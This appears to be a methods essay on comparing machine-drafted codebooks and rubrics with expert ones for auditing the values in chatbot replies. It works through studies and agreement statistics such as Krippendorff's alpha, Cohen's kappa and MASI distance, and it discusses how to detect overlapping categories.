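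Raters may also approve a codebook they would not have written. In a test for *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders first wrote their own rubrics for business cases and then looked at one they knew a machine had written. They called it acceptable or mainly acceptable every time. Yet their own rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria and differed from one another by an average of 3.6. Graders who differ this much can evidently accept several different rubrics for the same task.

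If two experts write codebooks independently, a researcher can check whether the machine draft differs from either one more than they differ from each other. With only one expert codebook, differences that would also arise between experts can look like errors in the machine draft.

### Coding the same texts with both

Matching and rating assess only the wording of the codebooks. To find out whether the differences matter, the researcher has coders apply both codebooks to the same replies and compares the results.

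When a machine draft splits an expert code in two, the researcher can undo the split by combining the two codes. Suppose coders using the expert codebook find self-direction in 60 of 200 replies. Coders using the machine draft mark 48 replies as Autonomy and 20 as Creativity, with eight replies marked as both. The combined codes cover 48 + 20 − 8 = 60 replies, so the rate is 30 percent with either codebook.

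A merge is harder to repair. If the expert codebook yields 50 replies for conformity and 10 for tradition, the machine draft might combine them into 60 for Respect for Family and Custom. The auditors couldn't tell from that total that the chatbot recommends deferring to particular people five times as often as to custom, so they would have to code the 60 replies again.

The two codebooks can have equal totals but pick out different replies. If the two sets of 60 share only 30 replies, they contain 90 different replies in total. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of texts in both sets by the number in at least one, is then 30/90, or 0.33. Switching codebooks would leave the overall share at 30 percent but could change other conclusions. For example, the 60 replies picked out with the expert codebook could be split evenly between family advice and work advice, while those picked out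 with the machine draft are split 45 to 15. An audit using the expert codebook would then find that the chatbot encourages independence equally often in both areas, while one using the machine draft would find that it does so three times as often in family advice.

Comparing a machine draft with an expert codebook requires a baseline, because two people who use the same codebook also disagree. A researcher can randomly assign at least two coders to each codebook and check whether coders with different codebooks disagree more than coders with the same one. The result also depends on the sample. If the machine draft lacks a code for hedonism but no reply in the sample expresses hedonism, the comparison won't reveal the omission.

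Skalnes and colleagues avoid this dependence by editing the texts. They took answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra to 105 health questions and had the model change each answer just enough to pass every criterion in a machine-written rubric. Another model then scored the edited answers with the expert rubric. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the machine rubric, the edited answers gained 11 percent of the expert criteria they had previously failed. With rubrics from a DeepSeek and a Qwen model, the gain was not significantly above zero. Answers edited to fail the machine criteria changed far more on the expert rubric, losing 55 to 70 percent of the criteria they had previously passed. Matching and score correlations had shown only that all three sets of rubrics were middling.

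The same test would work for values. A researcher could rewrite a neutral reply until it satisfied a machine-drafted rule for tradition, such as "respect the wishes of parents or elders". Experts would code the new reply as conformity, which would expose the fault in the rule even if no reply in the original sample had done so.

### Comparisons of codebooks built from data

Most published comparisons of whole codebooks concern codes drawn from data, with no theory to fix the definitions. An early example, *ChatGPT for Education Research* (Barany, Nasiar and colleagues, 2024), compared four ways of building a codebook from three transcripts of online mathematics tutoring. The model, GPT-4, could take in only about 100 lines at a time. Four researchers worked separately, one on each method. Four pairs of coders, who did not know how their codebook was made, then coded the transcripts, discussed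 their disagreements and coded a fourth transcript.

The table gives the coders' ratings out of five and their agreement on the fourth transcript, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Nine categories appeared in at least two codebooks, and the table also shows how many of these each codebook contained.

| | Human only | Human draft, GPT-4 refinement | GPT-4 draft, human refinement | GPT-4 only |
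|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | 9 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Minutes of work | 220 | 245 | 167 | 113 |
| Ease of use | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Clarity | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Mutual exclusivity | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Exhaustiveness | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Mean kappa, fourth transcript | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Shared categories, of 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

The mixed methods did best, and the GPT-4 codebook had the most overlap between codes. The human codebook lacked three of the nine shared categories and scored lowest for exhaustiveness, so it was not a gold standard. But each method had only one developer and one pair of raters, so individual skill or taste could explain much of the difference. The pair that reached a kappa of 0.70 also met more often than the others to discuss the codes.

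One of the omissions is debatable. The GPT-4 codebook had a code called Questioning and Check-in, which Barany and colleagues matched to the category of checking in. They recorded the separate category of questioning as missing, but another researcher might have recorded the two categories as merged.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026) describes a more detailed matching exercise, also with codes developed from the data. Three medical students built a codebook of 49 codes from a focus group in which four other students discussed a training tool. GPT-4o drafted 137 codes from the same transcript. Two of the three coders judged that 43 of these agreed with a human code, 36 were reasonable alternatives, and 58 were unreasonable because they were illogical or the text did not support them. GPT-4o produced no match for 21 of the 49 human codes,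 including most of those about clinical skills.

The "reasonable alternative" label separates good additions from bad ones. Counting reasonable alternatives as well as agreement raises GPT-4o's precision from 31 percent to 58 percent. GPT-4o produced many codes partly because the prompt asked for one to three for each of 48 excerpts. The judges had also written the codebook that served as the standard. They described themselves as novices, so the study compares GPT-4o with careful students rather than experts.

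Newer models came closer to human coding on the main themes in *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (van den Berkmortel, Westra and colleagues, 2026). Two researchers built codes from 317 newspaper articles, and so did GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three analyses found that early praise for nurses as heroes gave way to strain and frustration. GPT-5 split the frustration theme into workforce strain and disputes over recognition and pay, with little loss of content. Both models omitted improvements in nurses' working conditions, which the researchers had included in their theme of initial praise. The analyses differed more on the final phase, which GPT-5 described as fading attention and a "new normal", while Gemini and the researchers described a new crisis of staff shortages.

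The researchers then asked both models to apply the human codebook to 31 of the articles. GPT-5 used the code for better internal conditions 28 times and Gemini used it 29 times, while the researchers used it 11 times. Both models therefore did pick out passages on working conditions once they had a code for them. A concept's omission from a draft may reflect how the model groups its material, and does not prove that the model cannot recognise the concept. Overall, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.487 between the main researcher and GPT-5, 0.507 between the main researcher and Gemini, and 0.703 between the two researchers.

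Comparing only the labels can make two codebooks seem much more alike than they are. *Evaluation of Inductive Coding with LLMs* (Dörfel and Ammoneit, 2026) compared ChatGPT's codes for a set of interviews with codes drawn from the data in a human content analysis. Most of the paired codes were similar in meaning, as measured by SBERT, a program that turns phrases into vectors. But the overall Jaccard index, which measures overlap, was low for the coded passages. Nearly half of the paired codes overlapped strongly in the text, while others did not overlap at all.

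### Evidence from scoring rubrics

Scoring rubrics are the closest parallel to value codebooks that researchers have tested on a large scale. Both list what a reader should look for in a reply, and a model can draft either. But a rubric measures how good a reply is. Experts also often write a new rubric for each question, while a value codebook needs the same definitions for every reply.

For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of replies in which people preferred one reply to the other. Human annotators wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the replies. Models then tried to pick the preferred reply with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the human rubric. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for four of the seven models.

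| Model | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

All seven models were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. Each model applied both kinds of rubric the same way, so the gap comes from the criteria. Extra computing did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0 percent with four sampled rubrics and 46.8 percent with 32. Zhang and colleagues also matched the criteria from five rubric-writing methods to the human ones. The methods recovered only 26 to 54 percent of the human criteria, and 54 to 76 percent of the machine criteria had no human counterpart.

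In one example, a user asks for code that converts every possible SQL query into the format of another database. The human rubric requires the reply to admit that covering all cases is unrealistic. The machine rubric instead requires particular software libraries and is written as if the impossible request could be met, so it favours the reply that falsely claims to handle everything. Each machine criterion looks sensible, so a quick review would probably miss the problem.

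The gap is this large partly because Zhang and colleagues selected hard cases, such as pairs in which the worse reply was longer, better formatted or more confident. That is why DeepSeek's model did worse than guessing when it had no rubric. On ordinary replies, human rubrics would probably have a smaller advantage.

Machine rubrics can also replace the intended construct with a related, plausible one. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026), a study of short-answer scoring, found that scoring with machine rubrics did not consistently perform as well as scoring with human ones. For one set of biology answers, the human rubrics were about how many scientific questions a student asked and whether those questions varied. The machine rubrics emphasised depth of understanding, which many teachers would consider important but the scores did not measure.

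General criteria, which apply to a whole task, are more like a codebook than criteria written for a single question. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested them with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote criteria for four datasets and then used them to score texts. On the two datasets of conversational and instruction-following replies, 82 to 91 percent of the distinct criteria corresponded to a human criterion, averaged across the models. On the two datasets of summaries, the averages ranged from 49 to 73 percent. These figures measure only precision, so a model that wrote one criterion matching a human one and missed all the others would score 100 percent.

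When the models applied their own criteria, each model's scores were fairly stable across prompts, but different models agreed less. An auditor who uses one model both to draft a codebook and to apply it may therefore get consistent scores that another model would not reproduce.

Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, which tests rubrics for assessing attempts to reproduce the experiments in research papers. With the best of four drafting methods, agreement between machine-rubric and reference-rubric scores approached the human baseline, although the criteria themselves became only modestly more similar. By comparison, scores from the best system in *Rubricon* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.43 with expert-rubric scores on four benchmarks. The result for reproduction rubrics may be better because a research paper spells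 out much of what a reproduction must contain, while the instructions in *RubricBench* leave important criteria unstated. A model that drafts a codebook from Schwartz's full text also has a detailed source.

Even so, Hong and colleagues' machine rubrics were often too fine-grained and biased toward high scores. A codebook with a similar bias could rank two chatbots correctly on self-direction and still overstate how often each expresses it.

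### Drafts from articles and theories

The largest study of codebooks drafted from scholarly texts tests the coders more than the drafts. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models and 165 crowd workers apply their 14 checked GPT-5.5 drafts, and the three researchers also coded the texts themselves. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most with each other, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven studies, the researchers' alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. Models and people also tended to disagree about the same texts.

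This is good evidence that recent models can apply a codebook about as consistently as attentive people who haven't trained together, but weak evidence about drafting, because all the coders used the same codebook. If GPT-5.5 had misread an article and the researchers had overlooked the mistake, everyone would have applied the same wrong definition. The quality of GPT-5.5's drafts also can't be separated from the quality of the checking in the study's results.

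One supplementary test comes closer to comparing codebooks. For three of the articles, Nakamura and colleagues had the original researchers' human codes for the same concept, and they found no systematic sign that they disagreed with those coders more than with one another. This suggests that the checked drafts kept roughly the original meaning, but the test was strict only for negative campaigning, where Nakamura and colleagues agreed closely with one another (alpha of 0.87). Their alpha was 0.41 for gun control and 0.27 for references to an adversary's domestic politics, so large departures from the original codes could have passed unnoticed. They also repeated their main analysis with detailed original codebooks from three papers and got similar results, but that analysis still compares coders who share a codebook.

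No published study seems to have directly compared a codebook that a current model drafted from a theory of values with one that experts built independently. De la Cruz Fernández and colleagues drafted value descriptions from Schwartz's theory, but experts then edited the draft, and the standard for comparison was a set of labelled texts. Luca Focsan and colleagues used an existing expert codebook, but for a theory of classroom discussion.

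Such a test would be affordable. Two experts could each write entries for the ten values from the same Schwartz text that the model receives, and separate groups of coders could apply the three codebooks to the same 200 replies. All three codebooks would have the same ten labels, so comparing labels would show ten matches out of ten however poor the model's draft was. The researchers would have to compare the inclusion and exclusion rules instead.

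## Measuring agreement between coders

Before researchers blame a machine-drafted codebook for a disagreement, they have to measure how much coders disagree when they share a codebook. The simplest measure is the percentage of replies on which the coders agree, but it makes codes that seldom apply look more reliable than they are. If hardly any replies express hedonism, two coders who answer "no" every time without reading will agree perfectly and be right almost every time. Krippendorff's alpha compares the coders' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance.

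### Observed and expected disagreement

The formula is:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Alpha falls below 0, the chance level, when coders disagree more often than chance would make them.

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 replies expresses stimulation. Both say yes to 8 replies, both say no to 84, and they disagree on the other 8. They agree on 92 percent of the replies, so observed disagreement is 0.08.

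To find the expected disagreement, the researcher pools all 200 codes. The 8 replies with two yeses and the 8 split replies supply 24 yeses, and the other 176 codes are noes. If the codes were unrelated to the replies, each reply's two codes would amount to two random draws from this pool. The chance of drawing a yes and then a no is 24/200 × 176/199, or 0.106. The reverse order is equally likely, so expected disagreement is 0.212. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.08/0.212, or 0.62, which means the coders disagree 38 percent as often as they would by chance.

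The second fraction contains 199 because the first code is no longer in the pool. This correction matters most in small samples. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives the example of two observers who judge ten items and agree on six. Their pool contains 14 zeros and six ones, so expected disagreement is 0.442. Observed disagreement is 0.4, so alpha is only 0.095.

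The same method works for larger teams, because the researcher can count disagreements over every pair of coders. Not everyone has to code every reply, as long as each reply has at least two codes. If coders record how strongly a reply expresses a value, the researcher can also count a gap between "weak" and "strong" as worse than one between "weak" and "moderate". This choice affects the result. For one set of numerical codes from four observers, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.74 when he treats the numbers as unordered labels, 0.82 when he treats them as ranks and 0.85 when he treats them as points on an even scale.

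Cohen's kappa differs from alpha mainly in estimating chance agreement from each coder's own rate of yeses instead of a rate pooled across coders. If one coder in the example gave all eight disputed yeses, kappa would be 0.63, slightly above alpha. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, recommend the pooled rate for measuring reliability because the aim is to learn how well any coders would agree, not just these two.

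### Why rare values get low scores

An alpha of 0.62 looks low for coders who agree on 92 replies out of 100. In the table, the number of replies they disagree on stays at eight, while how often the value occurs varies.

| Both yes | Both no | Split | Agreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 46 | 8 | 92% | 0.503 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 84 | 8 | 92% | 0.212 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 91 | 8 | 92% | 0.095 | 0.16 |
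| 0 | 92 | 8 | 92% | 0.077 | −0.04 |

When nearly every code is a no, two codes drawn at random will usually match, so chance produces little disagreement. The same eight splits are then a larger share of that chance disagreement. Artstein and Poesio show that for a rare code the coefficient is close to the proportion of one coder's yeses that the other coder also marked yes. The 84 shared noes therefore hardly affect it. If the eight splits divide evenly, each coder said yes to 12 replies, and the other coder agreed on eight of them. That proportion is 0.67, a little above the coefficient's exact value of 0.62.

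Statisticians dispute whether this is a fault. Krippendorff argues that it is not, using the example of two doctors who test the same 1,000 people for a rare disease. Each doctor finds one case, but in different people. They agree on 998 results, and alpha is −0.0005. Krippendorff considers that score correct, since nobody should trust a test whose positive results never coincide. Gwet (2013) quotes this defence in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients* in order to argue against it.

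Gwet replies that a coefficient of agreement must be high when raters strongly agree, and that a test's power to detect a rare condition is a separate question that needs other statistics. He also reverses the example, so that nearly everyone has the disease and each doctor declares a different person healthy. Alpha is just as low, even though the doctors have correctly identified 998 patients.

Krippendorff's argument is stronger for a value audit, because the audit publishes the number of yeses. Artstein and Poesio describe an older coefficient, S, which assumes that chance would produce yeses and noes equally often. S is 0.84 for all four rows of the table, including the last, where the coders never both answered yes. An auditor who relied on S could publish the share of replies coded for stimulation without evidence that two readers can identify the same ones.

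Gwet's complaint still partly applies when a sample contains only one or two instances of a value, because alpha is then low or erratic whether or not the codebook entry is good. Krippendorff's rule of thumb, as Artstein and Poesio report it, is that each category should occur often enough to yield at least five agreements by chance. If each coder says yes to 12 percent of replies, both will say yes by chance to 1.44 percent, so the sample needs about 350 replies. At 2 percent, it needs 12,500. Auditors can save work by adding replies that probably express the rare value, but alpha will be higher for this enriched sample than for ordinary replies because the value is more common in it.

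### Thresholds

Krippendorff's customary advice is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.800, and to reject anything lower. The advice came from experience with one use of coded data, testing for correlations between two coded variables. Reidsma and Carletta report in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that Krippendorff observed in 1980 that such correlations tend to be insignificant when reliability is below 0.8.

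Random coding errors make relationships in the data look weaker. Suppose a chatbot truly expresses self-direction in 40 percent of its family advice and 20 percent of its work advice. If coders get one reply in ten wrong at random, they will on average report 42 and 26 percent, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. With more errors or fewer replies, the auditors could miss the difference.

Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff was "highly tentative and cautious" about the lower threshold, 0.67, and that he later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of a manual for coding software, summarises his more recent advice as aiming for 1 and choosing the cut-off according to how much depends on the results. In medicine, many researchers accept values above 0.4, while one textbook on content analysis concludes that only 0.90 or above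 would satisfy everyone.

A fixed cut-off also doesn't account for the pattern of the disagreement. Reidsma and Carletta showed this with simulated data, where they knew the correct label for each of 3,000 items. They corrupted the labels to imitate human error, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. When the errors were random, the network learned the real pattern even from labels with low reliability. When the simulated coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its test scores overstated its real performance. If the real pattern was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8.

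Audits face a similar problem even when no neural network is involved. If each coder said yes to four of the eight split replies, both report that 12 percent of replies express stimulation. If one coder said yes to all eight, perhaps because she counts any suggestion of travel, she reports 16 percent and her colleague reports 8. Alpha is 0.62 in both cases. Auditors should therefore publish the share of replies in which each coder found each value, and read the disputed replies, regardless of alpha.

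Sampling error also makes the thresholds harder to apply. With only 100 replies, a standard approximation puts the 95 percent confidence interval for the alpha of 0.62 at roughly 0.38 to 0.86, which covers all three of Krippendorff's bands.

In *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, Passonneau (2006) argues that how much agreement researchers need depends on how they will use the data. The example supports this. With an alpha of 0.62, researchers can still conclude that fewer than one reply in five expresses stimulation, because the share in the sample is only 16 percent even if every disputed reply expresses it. They could not conclude that the share had risen from 10 to 14 percent since the previous version of the chatbot, because the choice of coder could account for the whole change. A single cut-off for all ten values would also tend to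 reject the rare ones, however carefully people coded them.

### Replies with several codes

A reply can express several values at once, so each coder may assign it a set of codes. If the researcher treats two sets as either the same or different, missing one code out of three counts as much as missing all three. Passonneau's MASI distance gives partial credit. It equals 1 minus the product of the Jaccard index of the two sets and an overlap weight. The weight is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a code the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing.

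Suppose a reply tells the would-be carpenter to make up her own mind and to help her parents find a new pharmacist. One coder marks it as self-direction and benevolence, and the other marks it as self-direction only. The sets share one code out of two, so the Jaccard index is 1/2. The first set contains the second, so the weight is 2/3. The product is 1/3, so the distance is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. If the second coder had also marked security, the index and the weight would both have been 1/3, and the distance would have been 8/9.

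To get alpha, the researcher averages these distances over the replies, divides by the average distance between sets paired at random, and subtracts the result from one. The formula is otherwise unchanged, but alpha is harder to interpret. Artstein and Poesio point out that other reasonable distance measures give different alphas for the same codes, so the usual thresholds do not directly apply.

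MASI also combines all the values into one figure, so coders who agree well on security and benevolence could reach a respectable alpha while disagreeing about nearly every instance of hedonism. An audit that reports a share for each of ten values needs a separate alpha for each yes/no code, and can add the MASI figure as a summary.

### People, runs, models and experts

An alpha of 0.80 supports different conclusions depending on who the coders were. Krippendorff distinguishes stability, a coder's ability to repeat their own work; replicability, agreement among independent coders with the same instructions; and accuracy, agreement with a trusted standard. He ranks stability as the weakest evidence and accuracy as the strongest, but none of the three shows that a code measures its construct.

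High agreement among people who work independently is evidence that another team using the codebook could get similar codes. Krippendorff recommends at least three coders, selected by stated criteria, who follow written instructions fixed in advance and do not discuss the texts. Many teams break these conditions by discussing hard cases or using the codebook's writers as coders, which tends to raise alpha. Two people who have argued for weeks about conformity and tradition may agree on where one ends and the other begins even if the written rule is vague, but a newcomer or a model has only the rule to go on.

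**Runs of one model.** When a model gives nearly the same codes on every run, auditors can use one run and expect another to produce similar figures. Such agreement is evidence only of stability. It is weaker evidence at a temperature of zero, which suppresses much of the variation the test is meant to measure. Other settings can also affect agreement. In a small test on 60 passages, Tamme and colleagues found that alpha across runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 0.76 to 0.82 when they reduced the model's reasoning budget. Turning reasoning off in Claude Sonnet 5 made almost no difference to its alpha.

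If several models agree when coding the same material, the results probably don't depend on which of them the auditors chose. This is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people, because models learn from much of the same text and may have acquired the same misreadings. Disagreement is a clear warning. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), seven models looked for six kinds of synchrony, such as synchronous dancing, in descriptions of other cultures. The average kappa was 0.23 between pairs of models and 0.57 between people, and people agreed better on all six kinds. On one of them, kappa was 0.92 for people and only 0.27 for models, so models may disagree about how to apply a definition that is clear to people.

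Agreement with experts can justify letting a model code replies that no expert has read, provided those replies are similar to the ones the experts coded and the experts' codes deserve trust. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) tests 46 models against codes settled by human experts. The researchers called a model reliable if its alpha with the experts was at least 0.80 and tentative if it was between 0.67 and 0.79. The confidence intervals of the top group overlapped, so alpha alone could not rank those models, and the researchers ran a second round of tests.

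Alpha treats the expert and the model as interchangeable, which hides the direction of the errors. It is 0.62 when an expert marks stimulation in 8 replies and the model marks it in those 8 and 8 more, doubling the share, and also when the model marks only 8 of the expert's 16, halving the share. Auditors who compare a model with experts therefore need to count false positives and false negatives separately.

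*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes adding the model to the group of human coders and recalculating alpha, to allow for disagreement among the humans themselves. If alpha does not fall, the model is no more of an outlier than another human coder would be.

Group size affects this test. Suppose any two people disagree on 8 percent of replies, the model disagrees with each person on 12 percent, and expected disagreement is 0.212 throughout. Adding the model to a group of three people raises average disagreement to 10 percent and lowers alpha from 0.62 to 0.53. In a group of ten people, the same model lowers alpha only to 0.59, because most pairs still consist of two people. A large group can therefore hide a poor model coder, so researchers should also report the model's agreement with each person.

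### Eight models and 48 codebooks

Tamme and colleagues measured agreement within and between models, using codebooks the models had drafted. The data came from 668 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted in one organisation on six topics, including AI training, teamwork and employee engagement. They left out the interviewer's questions and divided the answers into 13,166 coding units, nearly all of 80 words or fewer.

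Eight models from five companies each drafted one codebook for each of six topics, for a total of 48. Each model then coded every unit three times with its own codebook and three times with a shared one. The researchers had chosen Claude Opus 4.8's codebook as the shared one before any were drafted. Because Opus's own codebook was also the shared one, each topic had 15 combinations of model and codebook. With three runs per combination, there were 270 runs across the six topics.

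Models could assign several codes to a unit, and the researchers calculated alpha with MASI distance. The table shows averages over the six topics. Its third column gives the share of units that received at least one code from the model's own codebook.

| Model | Codes per codebook | Units coded (%) | Alpha across runs, own codebook | Alpha across runs, shared codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.2 | 74.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
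| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.0 | 74.5 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.5 | 67.0 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.8 | 70.0 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 60.6 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.3 | 65.7 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.5 | 23.5 | 68.1 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek v4-pro | 25.0 | 66.3 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Alpha between runs of the same model on its own codebook ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. Between different models on the shared codebook, it averaged about 0.69 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.72 depending on the topic. By the customary thresholds, most models look reliable on their own, but together they support only tentative conclusions. A team that used Fable 5 alone could truthfully report an alpha of 0.92, and readers might not realise that other models would assign many codes differently.

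Some of the disagreement between models is inconsistency that also appears when one model repeats the coding. On the shared codebook, alpha across runs averages 0.84 over the eight models, so two runs of the same model disagree about 16 percent as much as they would by chance. For two different models, the figure is 31 percent. Roughly half of the disagreement between models therefore comes from differences in how they read the codebook or the interviews.

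Models from the same company agreed only slightly more than models from different companies. The four Anthropic models had an average alpha of about 0.71 with one another, and the other four, each from a different company, had 0.68. The difference may come from the shared codebook, which an Anthropic model wrote.

The models also did not apply their own codebooks more consistently than Opus's, which they shared. Five of the seven models with both codebooks to compare were slightly more consistent with the shared one, and no difference exceeded 0.024. A high alpha therefore does not show that a model has drafted a good codebook, or even one that suits it.

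Alpha does not help in choosing between the drafts either. GPT-4.1 averaged 15 codes and Grok 4.5 averaged 23.5, yet their alphas on their own codebooks were almost equal. The choice would still affect the findings, because GPT-4.1 left 39 percent of the units without a code and Opus left 26 percent. More codes did not guarantee wider coverage, since DeepSeek's model had the most codes but coded fewer units than Opus or Sonnet.

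Uncoded units also complicate the alphas. When two coders both assign no codes to a passage, this counts as perfect agreement, so part of each score reflects agreement that a passage contains nothing relevant. The researchers also treated a unit as uncoded when a model accidentally skipped it. A value audit could have the same problem if many replies only fix spreadsheets or convert measurements. In that case, the auditors should also report alpha for the replies that at least one coder marked.

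No humans coded the interviews, so nobody knows which codebook was best or which codes were right. The models also drafted each codebook only once and without a theory, so the figure of 0.69 does not predict the results of value audits.

The shared codebook also came from a single model, and another model's draft might have produced more agreement or less. To check, Tamme and colleagues would have had to run every model on every codebook, which would have taken 1,152 runs instead of 270. A value audit could run the full comparison on a smaller scale. Three models could each draft rules for the ten values, and each could then apply all three drafts three times, for 27 runs. With 200 replies, that makes 5,400 codings, which would cost about 50 dollars at the study's highest rate, or more if the replies are longer than the interview passages.

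## Finding and resolving overlapping categories

A low alpha shows that coders disagree, but not why. The coders may be reading carelessly, or two codes may fit the same reply. Suppose two coders each assign one code to each of 100 advice replies. The table shows how often each pair of codes occurs.

| | Coder B: conformity | Coder B: tradition | Coder B: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: conformity | 20 | 10 | 0 |
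| Coder A: tradition | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Coder A: other | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The coders disagree on 20 of the 100 replies, so observed disagreement is 0.20. Of their 200 codes, 60 are for conformity, 60 for tradition and 80 for other, so expected disagreement is 0.663. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.663, or 0.70, which would support tentative conclusions by the customary thresholds.

But every disagreement is between conformity and tradition. The coders always agree on whether a reply recommends some kind of deference. Among the 60 replies that do, their alpha for choosing between the two codes is only 0.34. Each coder assigns each code to 30 replies, so comparing their totals would not reveal the problem.

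### How drafts come to overlap

Some overlapping codes are near-synonyms, like the four monitoring codes in GPT-4o's draft for self-regulated learning. A draft for the advice replies might list both Family Obligation and Respect for Parents' Wishes. People propose near-synonyms too. For *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) asked annotators whether any values were missing from a list of 54, and received 48 suggestions, such as being fair and being modern. The list already covered most of them, so the researchers recommended extending the descriptions of existing values instead of adding codes.

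A draft can also list a narrow category beside a broader one that includes it, such as Obedience to Managers beside Conformity. Every reply that fits the narrow category also fits the broad one, so a coder who may choose only one has to guess which the codebook's author wanted. Kiesel and colleagues avoid this by putting narrow and broad values on separate levels. Annotators choose among specific values such as "be polite" and "be honoring elders", and both automatically count towards the broader category of interpersonal conformity.

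Other codes are distinct in theory, but a single reply does not show which applies. A chatbot might tell the would-be carpenter, "It would be best to take over the pharmacy, as your family expects." Her family may expect it because her father wants it or because every generation has done it. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, note that signs of a value are often implicit and may become clear only from the surrounding text. In an audit, that text includes the user's question. Showing coders the question may settle some disputes without changing the codebook.

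### Detecting overlap

When expert codes serve as the reference, a confusion table also shows which category is mistaken for which. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked language models to identify the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. The reference labels came from two other models that agreed on every text, and at least one of two human annotators independently chose the same label for 95 percent of the texts.

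The 20 models in the main analysis labelled 13.7 percent of the tradition texts as conformity, but only 2.3 percent of the conformity texts as tradition. Labelling tradition as conformity was 4.48 times as common as expected from the models' general labelling habits. In the texts that at least half of the models mislabelled, the usual mistake was to treat an inherited practice as obedience. By contrast, the models confused stimulation and hedonism in both directions, at rates of 18.2 and 14.5 percent. The prompt gave the models only the names of the values, so the errors reflect what the models already associate with those words.

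If coders can assign several codes to a reply, researchers can also count how often two codes occur together. Suppose Conformity and Tradition each apply to 40 of 100 replies. By chance, about 16 replies would have both. If 36 do, coders are probably treating the codes as synonyms. If one code is part of another, the overlap is lopsided. For example, 18 of the 20 replies coded as Obedience to Managers might also be coded as Conformity, while only 18 of the 40 Conformity replies are coded as Obedience to Managers.

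Two codes can rarely appear together and still be hard to tell apart. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of 2,648 news articles and extracts from political manifestos in nine languages. Sixty-six people with research experience in values annotated it for the 19 values of Schwartz's refined theory. Tradition and conformity appeared in the same sentence 0.33 times as often as expected by chance. But the guidelines told annotators to look for the dominant value, so a sentence that fitted both codes usually received only one. Under such a rule, overlap shows up as disagreement between coders about which code to apply.

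The same counts can reveal unexpected pairs. Tradition and hedonism occurred together 2.41 times as often as expected, apparently because the articles mentioned festivals and national celebrations. The two codes have quite different definitions, so this pattern probably comes from the texts rather than the codebook.

Researchers can test a draft codebook before anyone codes a real reply. They shuffle the codebook's examples, remove the labels, and ask new coders to assign each example to a category using only the definitions and rules. If coders place an example of tradition under conformity, either the example or one of the two entries needs revision.

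The *ValuesML* project used a similar exercise for training. *Values in News and Political Manifestos* (Reitis-Münstermann, Schulze Brock and colleagues, 2024), the project's expert-built codebook, describes flashcards that show a sentence and four possible answers. The project team revised or dropped cards when they could not agree on the answer. That makes sense for teaching, but a test of a machine draft should keep the disputed examples, because they show where the entries fail.

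Some examples will fit two codes even in a good codebook. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score the 40 items of a questionnaire that Schwartz helped to write. The model found the intended value in every item, but also one or two others in 17 of them. An item about curiosity, written for self-direction, also scored 0.9 out of 1 for stimulation. The model may have read too much into some items, but even Schwartz's questionnaire would probably fail a rule that every example must fit exactly one code.

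### Overlap in the theory and overlap in the draft

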